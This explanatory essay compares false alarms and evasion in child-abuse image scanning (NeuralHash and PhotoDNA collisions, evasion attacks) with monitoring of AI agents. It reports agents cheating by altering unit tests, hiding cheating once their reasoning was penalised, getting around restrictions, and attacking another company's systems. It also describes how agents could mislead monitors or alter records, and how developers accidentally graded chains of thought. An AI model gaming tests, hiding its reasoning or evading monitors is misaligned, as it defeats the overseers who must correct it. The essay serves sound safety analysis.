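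Apple's promised rate of one wrongly flagged account in a trillion holds only if one false match in an account does not make another more likely. Suppose that one account in a million has a false-match rate of one in a thousand photos, perhaps because its owner is a photographer who shoots thousands of similar portraits against the same background. With 100,000 photos, that account would collect about 100 false matches and almost certainly cross the threshold. The rate of wrongly flagged accounts would then be about one in a million, a million times higher than Apple promised.

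Apple's test would have been very unlikely to reveal such accounts, because a random sample of 100 million photos would include only about a hundred of theirs, and the expected number of false matches among those is 0.1. No published evidence shows that accounts like this exist, and Apple's second hash and human reviewer might well have caught the mistake. But a second hash, like a second monitor, helps only where its errors differ from the first one's. Errors are not independent at all if somebody makes false matches on purpose.

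### What happened to the reports

Evidence from real scanning comes from services that scan content on their own servers. It is patchy, and much of it is about what police did with reports rather than how the detectors performed.

In 2022 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, published figures it had obtained from the Irish police. In 2020 the police received 4,192 referrals from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. They confirmed 852 of these, about 20%, as child abuse material. Another 471, about 11%, were not abuse material, and some showed children playing on a beach. The council also found that the police had kept data on people they had cleared.

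The 11% is a share of referrals, not the detectors' false-positive rate. A false-positive rate is a share of all the innocent items examined, and nobody has published that number for these services. The detectors may have correctly passed over billions of harmless images. About two-thirds of referrals fell into neither group, so the figures don't show that 80% were mistaken. They do show that hundreds of reports about innocent material reached the police of one small country in a year, after providers and the National Center had handled them.

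A report can also correctly identify abuse material but implicate an innocent person. In the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, prosecutors declined to open about 2,300 investigations in 2024 because the people referred to them had done nothing wrong. According to Wilde, attackers had hijacked those people's social media accounts and posted abuse material from them. The detectors had worked as intended, so better image matching would not have prevented these referrals. A prosecutor still had to read each one before dropping it, in a unit where thirteen prosecutors completed about 14,800 investigations in 2025.

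Kashmir Hill reported the best-known individual case in the New York Times in August 2022. A father in San Francisco had photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied the photos to Google, whose software flagged them. Google closed his account and reported him. The police obtained a warrant for his data, investigated and concluded that he had committed no crime. Google still refused to restore the account, which held his email, contacts and family photos. The photos were new, so a system that matched only known images would almost certainly have ignored them.

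Few measured error rates exist for detectors of new images. Wilde reports internal research by the North Rhine-Westphalia prosecutors in which classifiers wrongly flagged 5 to 7% of harmless files on seized devices, including pictures of babies in nappies and of flowers. The prosecutors had tuned these research tools to miss as little as possible, which makes sense when they already have a warrant and a person will review the results. A messaging company would choose a stricter cut-off and accept more misses.

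In its December 2023 report on the temporary law that permits voluntary scanning, the European Commission found the data from providers and member states too incomplete and inconsistent to reach a firm conclusion on whether the law was proportionate. That is an unsatisfactory basis for renewing the law, though missing data are not evidence that the scanning works badly. Meanwhile, Leibniz-HBI's *EU Extends Voluntary Chat Control* notes that a false positive can still send someone's private pictures to a reporting agency.

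### The scientists' letters and the reply

Security researchers have used the base-rate argument against the EU proposal for years. In July 2023, more than 300 scientists predicted in an open letter that scanning a single app would produce millions of errors a day. Two academics, Troncoso and Preneel, defended the letter in Euronews, writing that AI-based detection would always produce a "huge number of false positives".

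The Canadian Centre for Child Protection replied the same month in *Claims by academic group calling for EU to abandon CSAM-blocking policies*. The Centre runs Project Arachnid, a system that finds known abuse images on the web and asks companies to remove them. Its director of IT objected that the scientists had predicted millions of errors while also complaining that no open evaluation of the technology existed. The director added that they had never said how many errors would be acceptable and seemed to mean zero. According to the reply, critics had made the same prediction about PhotoDNA, an older system for matching known images, and "the false positive apocalypse has never materialized". The Centre argued that speed cameras and airport scanners also make mistakes, and that societies respond with procedures that protect innocent people.

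Nearly 500 researchers from 34 countries repeated the argument in a new letter in September 2025, after a revised draft of the law dropped scanning of text and audio but kept it for images and web addresses. Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal* summarises their view that no evidence shows AI can distinguish abuse images from, for example, consensual pictures between teenagers accurately enough for enforcement. They also objected to scanning for known images, and wrote, in a sentence Muffett reproduces in *it is simply not feasible to perform detection*, that no filter could be acceptably accurate for hundreds of millions of users. Breyer's *‘Danger to Democracy’* quotes them as expecting unacceptable rates of both false positives and misses.

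The latest letter had more than 600 signatories by 2 December 2026, according to TechRadar. They warn that an error rate of just a few percent would expose the data of millions of people, according to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026). They also say perceptual hashing is much less precise and secure than its promoters first claimed. They support Parliament's position that only suspects identified by a judicial authority should have their messages analysed. That limit would raise the base rate of illegal material among the messages examined and protect everyone else's privacy.

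Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides are discussing different detectors. A service that carries a billion photos a day, nearly all harmless, would get about 30 false matches a day at the rate Apple measured for known images, one in 33 million. At 5%, the lower of the German rates for new images, it would get about 50 million. A classifier would need a false-positive rate of one in a million to reduce that to 1,000 a day, and the stricter cut-off would miss more abuse. The Centre's long experience with matching is good evidence that accidental errors in matching are manageable, but it is weak evidence about classifiers, and it dates from 2023, before the two later letters. The scientists' prediction of millions of errors is plausible for classifiers run on everyone's messages, but looks too pessimistic for accidental errors in known-image matching.

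The Centre is right that "acceptable" needs a number. That number should come from tests on ordinary traffic, but such tests are scarce even for matching. Wilde notes that independent researchers cannot use the real databases and must test on substitutes. The industry often claims that hash matching produces one false match in a trillion, a figure separate from Apple's claim about accounts, but no one has published how this figure was calculated.

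For new images, Wilde goes further and argues that nobody can establish the error rate, because there can be no representative sample of material that no one has identified. This argument is more convincing for misses than for false alarms. A provider could have people review a random sample of flags and count how many are wrong, although reviewers would sometimes disagree about a person's age. To count the abuse images its classifier missed, the provider would need people to inspect a vast number of private pictures. For the same reason, a developer can measure its agent monitor's false alarms much more easily than its misses.

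### What developers publish about their monitors

OpenAI tests its internal monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people try to get past the monitor. Tests on recorded incidents can show what the monitor misses, but they show very little about false alarms because every case is a real incident. Audits of ordinary traffic are more useful for measuring false alarms because they include innocent runs in their usual proportion.

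OpenAI paused internal access to a model built to work alone for long periods after the model got around restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) explains that the company later restored limited access with a monitor that follows the whole trajectory. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version "deliberately conservative" and has since tuned it to interrupt less often. When the company replayed a small set of past cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and staff judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI doesn't report how often the monitor interrupted innocent work, before or after the tuning.

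For more serious alarms, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that pages the safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the flag is false. This rule makes sense if such alarms are rare. If they came several times a day, research would keep stopping, or staff would start to accept weaker proof. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches, but here too it publishes no false-alarm rate.

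Outside customers have less say in how flags are handled. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide for developers who build on its models, warns that the monitor may flag legitimate activity and that a flag does not prove anyone broke a rule. The monitor can still stop the conversation, and the interface has no general way to resume it. Because the check runs alongside the work, some of the agent's actions may already have taken effect. If the agent was moving records between two databases, for example, the customer could be left with half of them in each. The alert may not include a reason. The guide gives no error rate either.

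Anthropic has published more about "auto mode", a feature of its coding agent Claude Code in which a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions so that the user does not have to approve each one. The classifier is meant to stop dangerous actions like those recorded in Anthropic's own incident log, which include an agent uploading an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster.

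gu-log (2026) summarises Anthropic's results for the two-stage classifier. On 10,000 real tool calls, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% and the full pipeline only 0.4%. The second stage therefore cleared about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, so the two stages don't make identical mistakes. But it also cleared some actions it should have caught. On 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, the miss rate rose from 6.6% with the first stage alone to 17% with the full pipeline. The 17% is a rough figure, because each case changes the rate by almost two percentage points. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the miss rate rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

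A false-positive rate of 0.4% applies to each tool call, and one job can involve hundreds of calls. If the classifier checks 100 harmless calls and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly blocks at least one is about 33%. If the errors cluster, it blocks fewer jobs but blocks those jobs repeatedly. A developer that reports a false-positive rate should therefore state whether the rate is per call, per run or per customer.

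An outside test of auto mode produced far worse figures. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports on 253 actions in routine software-maintenance tasks, such as restarting a service or deleting old files. The test varied how precise the user's instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode wrongly blocked 19.8% of the acceptable actions and let through 81% of the unacceptable ones. Of its 49 blocks, 27 (55%) were correct. Because 56% of all the actions in the test were unacceptable, a blocked action was no more likely to be unacceptable than one picked at random. The same 55% would be a respectable share if unacceptable actions were rare.

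This does not refute Anthropic's figures. The testers chose situations in which the limits of the agent's authority were hard to judge, and they relied mainly on another Claude model to label the actions, with some human checking. Nearly half of the misses never reached the last tier of checks. Together, the two sets of results show that a false-positive rate is specific to the kind of work on which it was measured, so the 0.4% could badly mislead a company that runs maintenance agents.

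Base rates can also be much lower than the one in 10,000 of the worked example. While investigating security incidents in its own tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan found signs of internet access, such as web addresses, in 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. These were not false alarms, because the first scan looked for internet access, not misconduct. Claude's review found the four incidents that the company already knew about. If it had wrongly flagged just 0.01% of the 9.2 million transcripts, investigators would have had about 920 false leads alongside the four real incidents.

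Very low false alarm rates seem possible when the target is narrow. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search what people had written to its models for harmful biological content. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from the company's own teams. Even if every flag was wrong, that would be about one false alarm per 110,000 chats. The count doesn't measure how much harmful content the model missed, and such content is probably easier to recognise than an agent exceeding its authority.

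### A paused task and a police report

How many false flags are tolerable depends on what happens after a flag. In the worked example, the monitor raises about 105 false alarms for each correct one. If it pauses the agent every time, the developer still benefits as long as preventing one case of serious misconduct matters more than avoiding 105 unnecessary pauses. That could easily be true if a pause lasts a few minutes and the misconduct could destroy a customer's data. If each flag were instead a report to the police, the same monitor would put about 105 innocent people under suspicion for every offender, and each of them could face what the father in San Francisco went through.

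The base-rate arithmetic is the same for agent monitoring as for message scanning, but the objection is weaker against agent monitoring, mainly because a developer can usually apologise for a pause and resume the task. In Claude Code, a mistaken block can cause little disruption. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the agent usually responds to a block by finding a safer way to do the job or asking the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions manually.

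Even when a single false alarm does little harm, a large number can do more, because a reviewer who has dismissed a hundred may not look closely at the next alarm. If tired reviewers wrongly dismiss a fifth of the correct flags, the monitor in the example effectively catches 76 cases instead of 95, and testing the monitor alone would not reveal the loss. OpenAI's July arrangement is exposed to this problem because the user who decides whether an alarm is false also wants the job finished. OpenAI has not published how often users resume a session they should have stopped.

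The comparison also changes when suspicion of an agent extends to the customer or employee whose instructions it was following. If a developer closes the customer's account or reports the case to the authorities because of a flag, a false alarm harms that person about as much as one from a message scanner would. The developer therefore needs a far lower false-positive rate for these actions than for pausing a task.

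## Hash collisions and other ways a detector is deceived

Apple's figure of one wrongly flagged account in a trillion covered only accidental errors. People who trade abuse images have good reason to cause errors on purpose, and so does anyone who wants an innocent person reported.

### Why tolerance for small changes leaves room for errors

A perceptual hash has to ignore small changes because pictures rarely stay identical as they circulate. Apps compress them, websites shrink them and people trim the edges.

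*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) describes how NeuralHash gets this tolerance. A neural network turns the picture into 128 numbers that describe its visual features. These numbers work like coordinates on a map, with similar pictures close together. The software then draws 96 fixed boundaries across the map and records which side of each boundary the picture is on as a one or a zero. These 96 digits form the code.

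A compressed copy is usually close to the original, on the same side of every boundary, so it gets the same code. But if the original is very near a boundary, a tiny change can push the copy across it, and the system misses the match. Two pictures that look nothing alike can also fall on the same side of all 96 boundaries and get the same code, which is called a collision.

Collisions must exist because there are far more pictures than codes. NeuralHash works on pictures of 360 by 360 pixels. With three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each value, there are 2^3,110,400 possible pictures but only 2^96 codes. Ordinary file hashes have collisions for the same reason, but someone searching for one can do little better than guess. A perceptual hash changes gradually as the picture changes, so the searcher can tell whether they are getting closer.

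Some systems, including Microsoft's PhotoDNA, match images whose codes are close but not identical, so their operators must decide how close the codes have to be. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, tested PhotoDNA on about 200,000 photos of celebrities' faces, using two settings from the range that earlier researchers had recommended. At the stricter setting, PhotoDNA wrongly matched one pair of different pictures and missed 24% of the near-identical ones. At the looser setting, it missed 18%, but the wrong matches rose to 32.

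### The collisions of August 2021

Apple had put a version of NeuralHash into its operating system before it announced the scanner. On 18 August 2021, about two weeks after the announcement, a pseudonymous programmer published a copy extracted from that software. Within hours someone else produced two clearly different images with the same hash, according to Vice's *Apple defends its anti child abuse imagery tech after claims of hash collisions*.

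Any two colliding images are enough to show a weakness, but to frame somebody, an attacker needs a harmless-looking image that matches a particular picture on the list, which is generally harder to make. Abelson and colleagues report that anonymous programmers had made several such images within 48 hours and published a toolkit for making more.

Apple replied that the extracted code was a generic version, not the one it would use for iCloud. It also said it had never meant to keep NeuralHash secret, because it wanted outside researchers to be able to check it. To guard against forged matches, Apple planned to rely on the second hash, which would be secret and run only on its servers, and then on human review. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher at Berkeley, agreed that forged images could at most annoy Apple's reviewers until they built a filter.

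This protects the individual user fairly well. An attacker would have to put at least 30 forged pictures into the victim's iCloud library and get them past a second hash that the attacker couldn't practise on. A reviewer would then have to mistake the pictures for images of child abuse.

Matthew Green, who teaches cryptography at Johns Hopkins University, told Vice that he expected the final version of NeuralHash to have collisions too. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* warns that the second hash might make the same mistakes as NeuralHash if it worked in much the same way and only used different features of the picture. The post therefore calls for Apple to publish figures on how much the two overlap. It also predicts that human review would prevent most false reports to the police but cope badly with large numbers. If attackers pushed a thousand accounts over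 the threshold and the second hash failed to stop them, reviewers would receive at least 30,000 pictures.

Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote *Bugs in our pockets*, complained more broadly in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) that Apple seemed never to have considered "the adversarial context of the system as a whole". This is too harsh about framing, because Apple had described the second hash about a week before the collision appeared. It is fairer about evasion, for which Educated Guesswork could find no clear countermeasure. Apple more or less assumed that nobody would bother to disguise a picture when they could turn off iCloud photo storage. A law that made scanning compulsory would remove that option and give offenders more reason to disguise their pictures.

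Later evidence supports Green. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel extracted NeuralHash from a newer iPhone system and also tested a version that appeared on Macs in early 2024. Both versions gave the same code to different people's faces. Apple reproduced all their results and told them it was looking into solutions. NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, although the company has not said what it is for. Because the scanner never launched, outsiders have not been able to test the second hash.

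### What the academic studies measured

Struppek and colleagues tested forged matches using a list of 20,580 dog pictures in place of the abuse list. They altered 10,000 unrelated photos and got 90.81% of them to match an entry on the list. Most of the altered photos looked much like the originals, though some had conspicuous patches of colour. The researchers aimed each photo at the entry whose code was already closest, so the test did not measure how easily a photo can be made to match a chosen entry. An attacker would need to know some of the codes. Apple kept its list secret, but anyone with a listed abuse image and a copy of NeuralHash can compute that image's code.

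Avoiding a match was even easier. Three versions of the attack changed the codes of 98.21% to 100% of photos, and the most restricted version altered only about 21 pixels per photo on average. These tests counted any change in the code as a success. In a further test, the researchers changed up to half of the code and still succeeded every time, so accepting close matches would not have solved the problem. Ordinary photo-editing software, which takes no technical skill to use, can also change about 1% to 37% of the code's bits, depending on the edit.

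Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, tested five other hashing methods, including Meta's PDQ. They assumed an attacker who can get the hash of any image but does not know how the method works. More than 99.9% of the altered images avoided detection while keeping their content. Adding altered copies to the list of known images would probably not help, because the alterations varied too widely to predict. Looser matching would make the attack harder, but Jain and colleagues estimate it would probably flag more than a billion images a day.

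In *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) object that such studies give the attacker too much freedom. They limited how far the attacker could change an image, allowed about 5,000 tries per image and gave the attacker no inside knowledge of the hash. Under these limits, every attempt to force a match with a chosen code failed on PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash. Evasion succeeded for at most 1% of images against PDQ, 28% against NeuralHash and 92% against PhotoDNA.

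Madden and colleagues conclude that all three hashes are notably robust, which is hard to reconcile with the 92%. The limits they place on the attacker also suit a scanner on a company's server better than one on a phone, whose owner can make unlimited tries and take the software apart. They cite an earlier attack on PDQ that succeeded for 73% of images after up to eight million tries. Their result on forced matches is more reassuring, but it too depends on the attacker having no inside knowledge, an assumption that stopped holding for NeuralHash in August 2021.

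Microsoft has never published the PhotoDNA algorithm, but Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, worked out a mathematical description that gives identical results on a large set of test images. With it they could force or avoid matches in seconds or minutes on a laptop, with success rates at or near 100%. Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the attacks work on the version in use, according to CyberInsider.

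Defences are improving too. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, tested one on eight neural-network hashes and cut the average success rate of evasion by fully informed attackers from 98.6% to 11.8%. Part of the defence is to alter a picture imperceptibly before it is first published, so that later copies are harder to disguise. A photo agency could do that, but a child-protection body first sees an abuse picture after an offender has circulated it. The other part compares many slightly noisy versions of the two pictures being matched. The defender must choose the noise, which would be difficult to guarantee on a phone that the attacker owns. The 11.8% is therefore weak evidence of how well client-side scanning would perform.

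Together, these studies are strong evidence that a capable person can get a known image past a scanner on their own device. They don't show how many offenders would try. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received more than 21 million reports in 2020, so many people evidently share child sexual abuse material where companies can find it. That might change if there were a toolkit that anyone could use to evade scanners.

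Some collisions occur without an attacker. Among 202,599 unaltered celebrity photos, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found 12 pairs of different pictures with the same NeuralHash code. The first collision appeared after about 70,000 photos. If the codes were random, it would be expected only after about 280 trillion. A comparison set of pictures without people had no collisions.

Twelve pairs is about one in 1.7 billion possible pairs. At that rate, checking photos against a list of a million similar portraits would produce one false match for roughly every 1,700 photos, whereas Apple measured one in 33 million. The true rate is surely much lower than one in 1,700, because neither the real list nor most people's photo libraries are made up of celebrity portraits. But the result supports the concern that false matches cluster in certain kinds of picture.

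NeuralHash also missed about two-thirds of the near-identical pictures in the collection. This figure somewhat overstates its failings, because the researchers included separate photos taken in almost the same pose, whereas Apple designed NeuralHash to recognise copies of one photo.

### Missed material, framed people and poisoned lists

When offenders disguise their pictures, the scanner fails to detect them and everyone else still loses privacy, but no additional person comes under suspicion. Framing harms a particular innocent person, and the threshold and human review are mainly meant to prevent it.

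Sending someone real abuse images may be a more worrying way to frame them than forging collisions. Abelson and colleagues note that people already harass journalists by sending them such images and then reporting the journalists to the authorities. Automatic reporting could make this easier on a large scale. A second hash and a human reviewer would both confirm the match, because the images are real. The hijacked accounts in North Rhine-Westphalia caused the same problem. Forging an image instead lets the attacker avoid handling illegal material, provided that someone else has supplied the code.

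Poisoning the list affects everyone whose phone carries it. A corrupt employee, a hacker or a government might add a picture unrelated to abuse, or keep a certain kind of abuse picture off the list. Apple explicitly assumed that the codes it received might include wrong entries, through error or coercion. It planned to publish a fingerprint of every version of the list so that users could check that their phone had the same list as everyone else's. This would expose a special list made for one person, but not a wrong entry that everyone had.

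Even the people who compile the list of banned images could miss an entry designed to flag other content. Abelson and colleagues warn that an attacker could submit a genuine abuse image, altered so that its code also matches a political photo. Staff reviewing it would see abuse and approve it. Apple's rule that two organisations under different governments must submit the same code would make this harder, but it would help less if both had received the image from the same source. Apple's human reviewers could still stop a false report, but a system that reported matches automatically would lack that protection.

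### Deceiving a monitor

A language model that monitors an agent judges a passage by its meaning and context, and may score the same passage differently on two occasions, so there is no fixed code to collide with. The agent also does not normally have a copy of the monitor, because the monitor runs on the developer's servers. This is an advantage over a scanner on a phone. Before Sun and colleagues added their defence, attackers with full knowledge of a hash evaded it 98.6% of the time on average, while attackers without that knowledge evaded it only 20.6% of the time.

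Keeping a detector secret is not enough if the attacker has unlimited tries, as the 99.9% success rate measured by Jain and colleagues shows. An agent also gets another try whenever it sees an action blocked and attempts a different version. A cap on repeated attempts, such as Claude Code's return to manual approval after three blocks in a row, therefore provides some defence against deception, as well as preventing the agent from getting stuck.

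A monitor that reads an agent's messages has a weakness that a photo scanner lacks, because the agent writes the text being checked. The agent can describe the same action in many ways without changing what the action does, whereas a person who disguises a photo must keep it recognisable or it loses its value to them. In published tests, researchers have misled language-model monitors into letting misconduct through.

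The risk may be greater if the agent and the monitor belong to the same model family. Models with similar training are likely to rate the same explanations as convincing, so an agent could use its own judgments to predict what would look innocent to the monitor. In a loosely similar case, Abelson and colleagues report that an alteration that defeats one image hash is likely to defeat many others, even though different companies designed them. A monitor from another developer might have different blind spots, but using it would require the company to send confidential work to a competitor.

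Agents can be framed too. They read web pages, emails and files written by strangers, and some of that text ends up in the record that the monitor examines. Someone who wanted to disrupt a business could try to make its agents look guilty so that the monitor kept stopping them. Stopping a single job does far less harm than a false police report, but the harm becomes serious if the business depends on its agents or if the developer suspends customers automatically.

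A monitor usually has no list to poison, but somebody still has to get its instructions right, and often a cut-off score and sometimes training examples too. The cut-off can be wrong even without an attacker. Suppose a developer takes 10,000 past runs it believes are innocent and sets the cut-off so that the monitor flags 100 of them. If 200 of the 10,000 actually contain misconduct and have the highest scores, the monitor will flag only half of them, and it will miss about half of any similar misconduct in future. Checking the highest-scoring runs by hand before setting the cut-off would catch this mistake, much as Apple's reviewer would catch a wrong entry on the list.

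### Whether the detector gets the real input

All of this assumes the detector is examining the real photo or record. Apple's scanning system depended on the phone's software to compute the code from the right photo, but the owner controls the phone and may have altered that software. Apple could rely to some extent on its tight control over what runs on an iPhone. But many Android phones no longer receive security updates, and Abelson and colleagues argue that those phones shouldn't be expected to protect a scanner's secrets.

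A monitor similarly depends on records made where the agent acts. The agent's reasoning normally comes straight from the servers that run the model, but the record of what it did may come from the machine it was working on, where it can create files and run programs. If the agent can also change the software or files that produce the record, even a perfect monitor may reach the wrong conclusion. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated after a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems. Those transcripts came from one serious incident, so the figure doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary work.

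Developers have a better remedy than the operators of a phone scanner because they usually own the machines. They can make the record on a separate system that the agent has no permission to change, and compare it with other evidence, such as the network's log of sites the agent contacted. A fingerprint of each entry, like the one Apple planned for its list, would reveal later changes but would not show whether the entry was accurate when it was written.

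This advantage shrinks when an agent works on a customer's computer. A coding agent on a programmer's laptop may send its reasoning through the servers of the agent's developer, but the developer learns the results of its actions only from data the laptop sends. The customer, or an agent with enough access to the laptop, could alter that data first. The developer is then in much the same position as Apple's server, judging material from a device it does not control.

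## How being watched changes what is written

Opponents of message scanning predict that innocent people will censor themselves, because software or a stranger checking its flags might misread what they write. They also predict that offenders will move to services without a scanner or disguise what they send. Either change would make a scanner less useful, even if it worked as intended.

### Self-censorship and adaptation among people

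The best-known evidence on self-censorship comes from 2013, when newspapers published documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about the US National Security Agency's collection of internet data. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics before and after the news. Views had been rising over the long term, but they dropped immediately after the news and then kept falling. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2017) found that people also searched Google less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government. In a 2013 survey of 520 American writers by the writers' association PEN, 16% said they had avoided writing or speaking about a topic because they thought it would attract surveillance.

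The traffic studies are more convincing than the survey because they record what people did, whereas PEN's respondents chose to answer and belonged to an organisation that campaigns for free expression. But comparing traffic before and after the leaks cannot fully separate their effect from other reasons interest in terrorism might have changed that summer. The studies also measured reactions to dramatic news about a spy agency. A grooming detector that reads people's conversations is a closer comparison than a scanner that matches only known abuse images, which gives most people much less to worry about. There is good evidence that surveillance makes some innocent people avoid lawful subjects, but it does not show how many would do so because of client-side scanning.

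Some organised criminals have clearly adapted to surveillance. In 2020, French and Dutch police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals. According to Europol, the EU's police agency, many of its users moved to a rival network, Sky ECC, which police then broke into too. These users had paid for special phones, and it is uncertain how far they resemble people who trade abuse images. US companies and others filed 21 million reports in 2020, about a decade after large platforms began scanning for known abuse images, so a great many offenders had evidently not adapted.

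A scanner's detection rate can fall over the years even if no offender changes their habits. Police arrest the people it detects, so those who remain are increasingly the ones it misses.

### When the monitor's verdict affects training

A person has to guess what a scanner looks for, and may guess badly, but training can adapt an AI agent to a monitor with much less guesswork. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program called a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If attempts flagged by a monitor also score lower, training favours anything that avoids a flag, even if the agent doesn't know the monitor exists. An agent can avoid flags by behaving well or by misbehaving without writing anything suspicious, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

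Baker and colleagues tested this at OpenAI. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes their experiments with a reasoning model that was still in training and in the same class as o1. The model received a partly finished software project and had to make all its unit tests pass. Unit tests are small programs that check whether other code works, so an agent can cheat by interfering with the tests instead of writing the code. To monitor the model, the researchers simply instructed GPT-4o, an earlier model, to look for cheating.

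During training, the agent discovered two ways of cheating that worked in nearly all the environments. Each time, the staff noticed and fixed the bugs that allowed it, and the cheating rate fell sharply. The researchers compared a monitor that saw only the agent's actions with one that also read its reasoning. The second monitor caught nearly everything the first caught, along with a large amount of cheating that the first missed.

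The researchers then gave the agent a lower reward whenever its reasoning triggered the monitor, and compared it with an agent trained without this penalty. The penalised agent solved more tasks honestly and cheated less often, but the monitor could detect almost none of the cheating that remained. In one example, the unpenalised agent wrote that it would skip all the tests and then did so. The penalised agent wrote reasoning that read like ordinary debugging, then changed a test so that it would always pass.

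The penalty can reduce flags far more than it reduces cheating, so a developer who counts only flags would overestimate how well it worked. Suppose an agent trained without the penalty cheats in 400 of 1,000 attempts, and the monitor flags 360 of those 400. With the penalty, the agent cheats in 200 attempts and the monitor flags four. Flags have fallen by about 99% and cheating by half, but undetected cases have risen from 40 to 196.

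During the experiment's penalty runs, the monitor could read only the reasoning, because the researchers wanted to study that kind of pressure in isolation. A monitor that also saw the changed test might have caught the cheating in the example. The result strongly suggests that penalties can make reasoning useless as evidence, but it doesn't show that penalised agents can hide their cheating from every kind of monitor.

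Penalties can also affect innocent reasoning. When misconduct is rare, most of a monitor's flags may be false, and a developer that penalized flagged reasoning would mostly train its agents to avoid harmless phrases that look suspicious. This avoidance is the closest parallel to self-censorship by innocent people, and it makes the text less informative without preventing any misconduct.

OpenAI concluded that developers should not put strong pressure on the reasoning of their most capable models. It accepted that unrestricted reasoning might be unfit to show to customers, and suggested that a separate model write a clean summary for them. Light pressure produced more capable and better-behaved models in the experiments, but the company warned that developers would struggle to tell when a model had started to hide its intentions.

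### Reasoning that developers graded by accident

OpenAI adopted a policy against grading chains of thought while training its reasoning models. In 2026 it disclosed that it had broken the policy by accident. A new automated system for checking training runs found that, for several released models, some of the graders (language models that scored each attempt) could read the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories.

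OpenAI looked for damage in three ways. It compared the scores graders gave with and without access to the reasoning, and found no effect it could easily measure. It also applied Guan and colleagues' monitorability score to the affected stages of training, where the score stayed fairly constant. It repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and again found no effect on the score. Finally, it ran experiments to find out how much pressure changes what models write. All but one exposed more samples to pressure than the accident had in any released model, and the properties OpenAI examined did not change substantially. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but said it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

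Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saw a draft before publication and wrote its own assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which mostly agrees with OpenAI. The reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had caused. The remaining concern was about rare but important statements, which OpenAI's tests could easily miss.

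The review illustrates this with a hypothetical case in which the model writes that it wants power for itself in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers the score only then. Since 1.5% of all trajectories are affected, that would be 15 in every million. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while still having it. The rest of its reasoning would look the same, so the monitorability score would not change.

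Comparing graders would not necessarily reveal such an effect either. OpenAI tested whether letting the grader read the reasoning changed scores more than slightly rewording its instructions did. If rewording alone changes 3% of scores, a 1% effect from reading the reasoning could go unnoticed. Small effects matter because training runs are large. Redwood Research estimated that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and that the hidden effect could have affected up to 1.5 billion of them.

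The reviewer put the chance that the accident had taught the models to suppress signs of this kind at roughly 3%. Even then, a model's reasoning would probably reveal an attempt to cause harm, because carrying out a harmful plan takes more thought than having a goal. But a developer would lose the early warning, and might train later models on the output of a model that had learned to suppress these signs. This criticism seems fair. OpenAI's evidence is fairly good against widespread damage, but it does little to rule out the loss of a rare confession, which is probably what a developer would most want to read.

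Anthropic made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, which calculates the score in training. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before anyone noticed. An earlier, separate error had exposed fewer episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training. The 8% and OpenAI's 1.5% do not measure which company did more harm, because the damage depends on how much the reasoning changed the scores. But two leading developers broke a simple rule without realising it, so a promise to follow the rule is unreliable unless software checks every training run.

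### Hard problems solved without written reasoning

A chain-of-thought monitor may also lack evidence when a model no longer needs to write its reasoning down. UK AISI tests for this by having models solve mathematics problems without writing any working. It rates each problem by how long a strong competition mathematics student would need to solve it.

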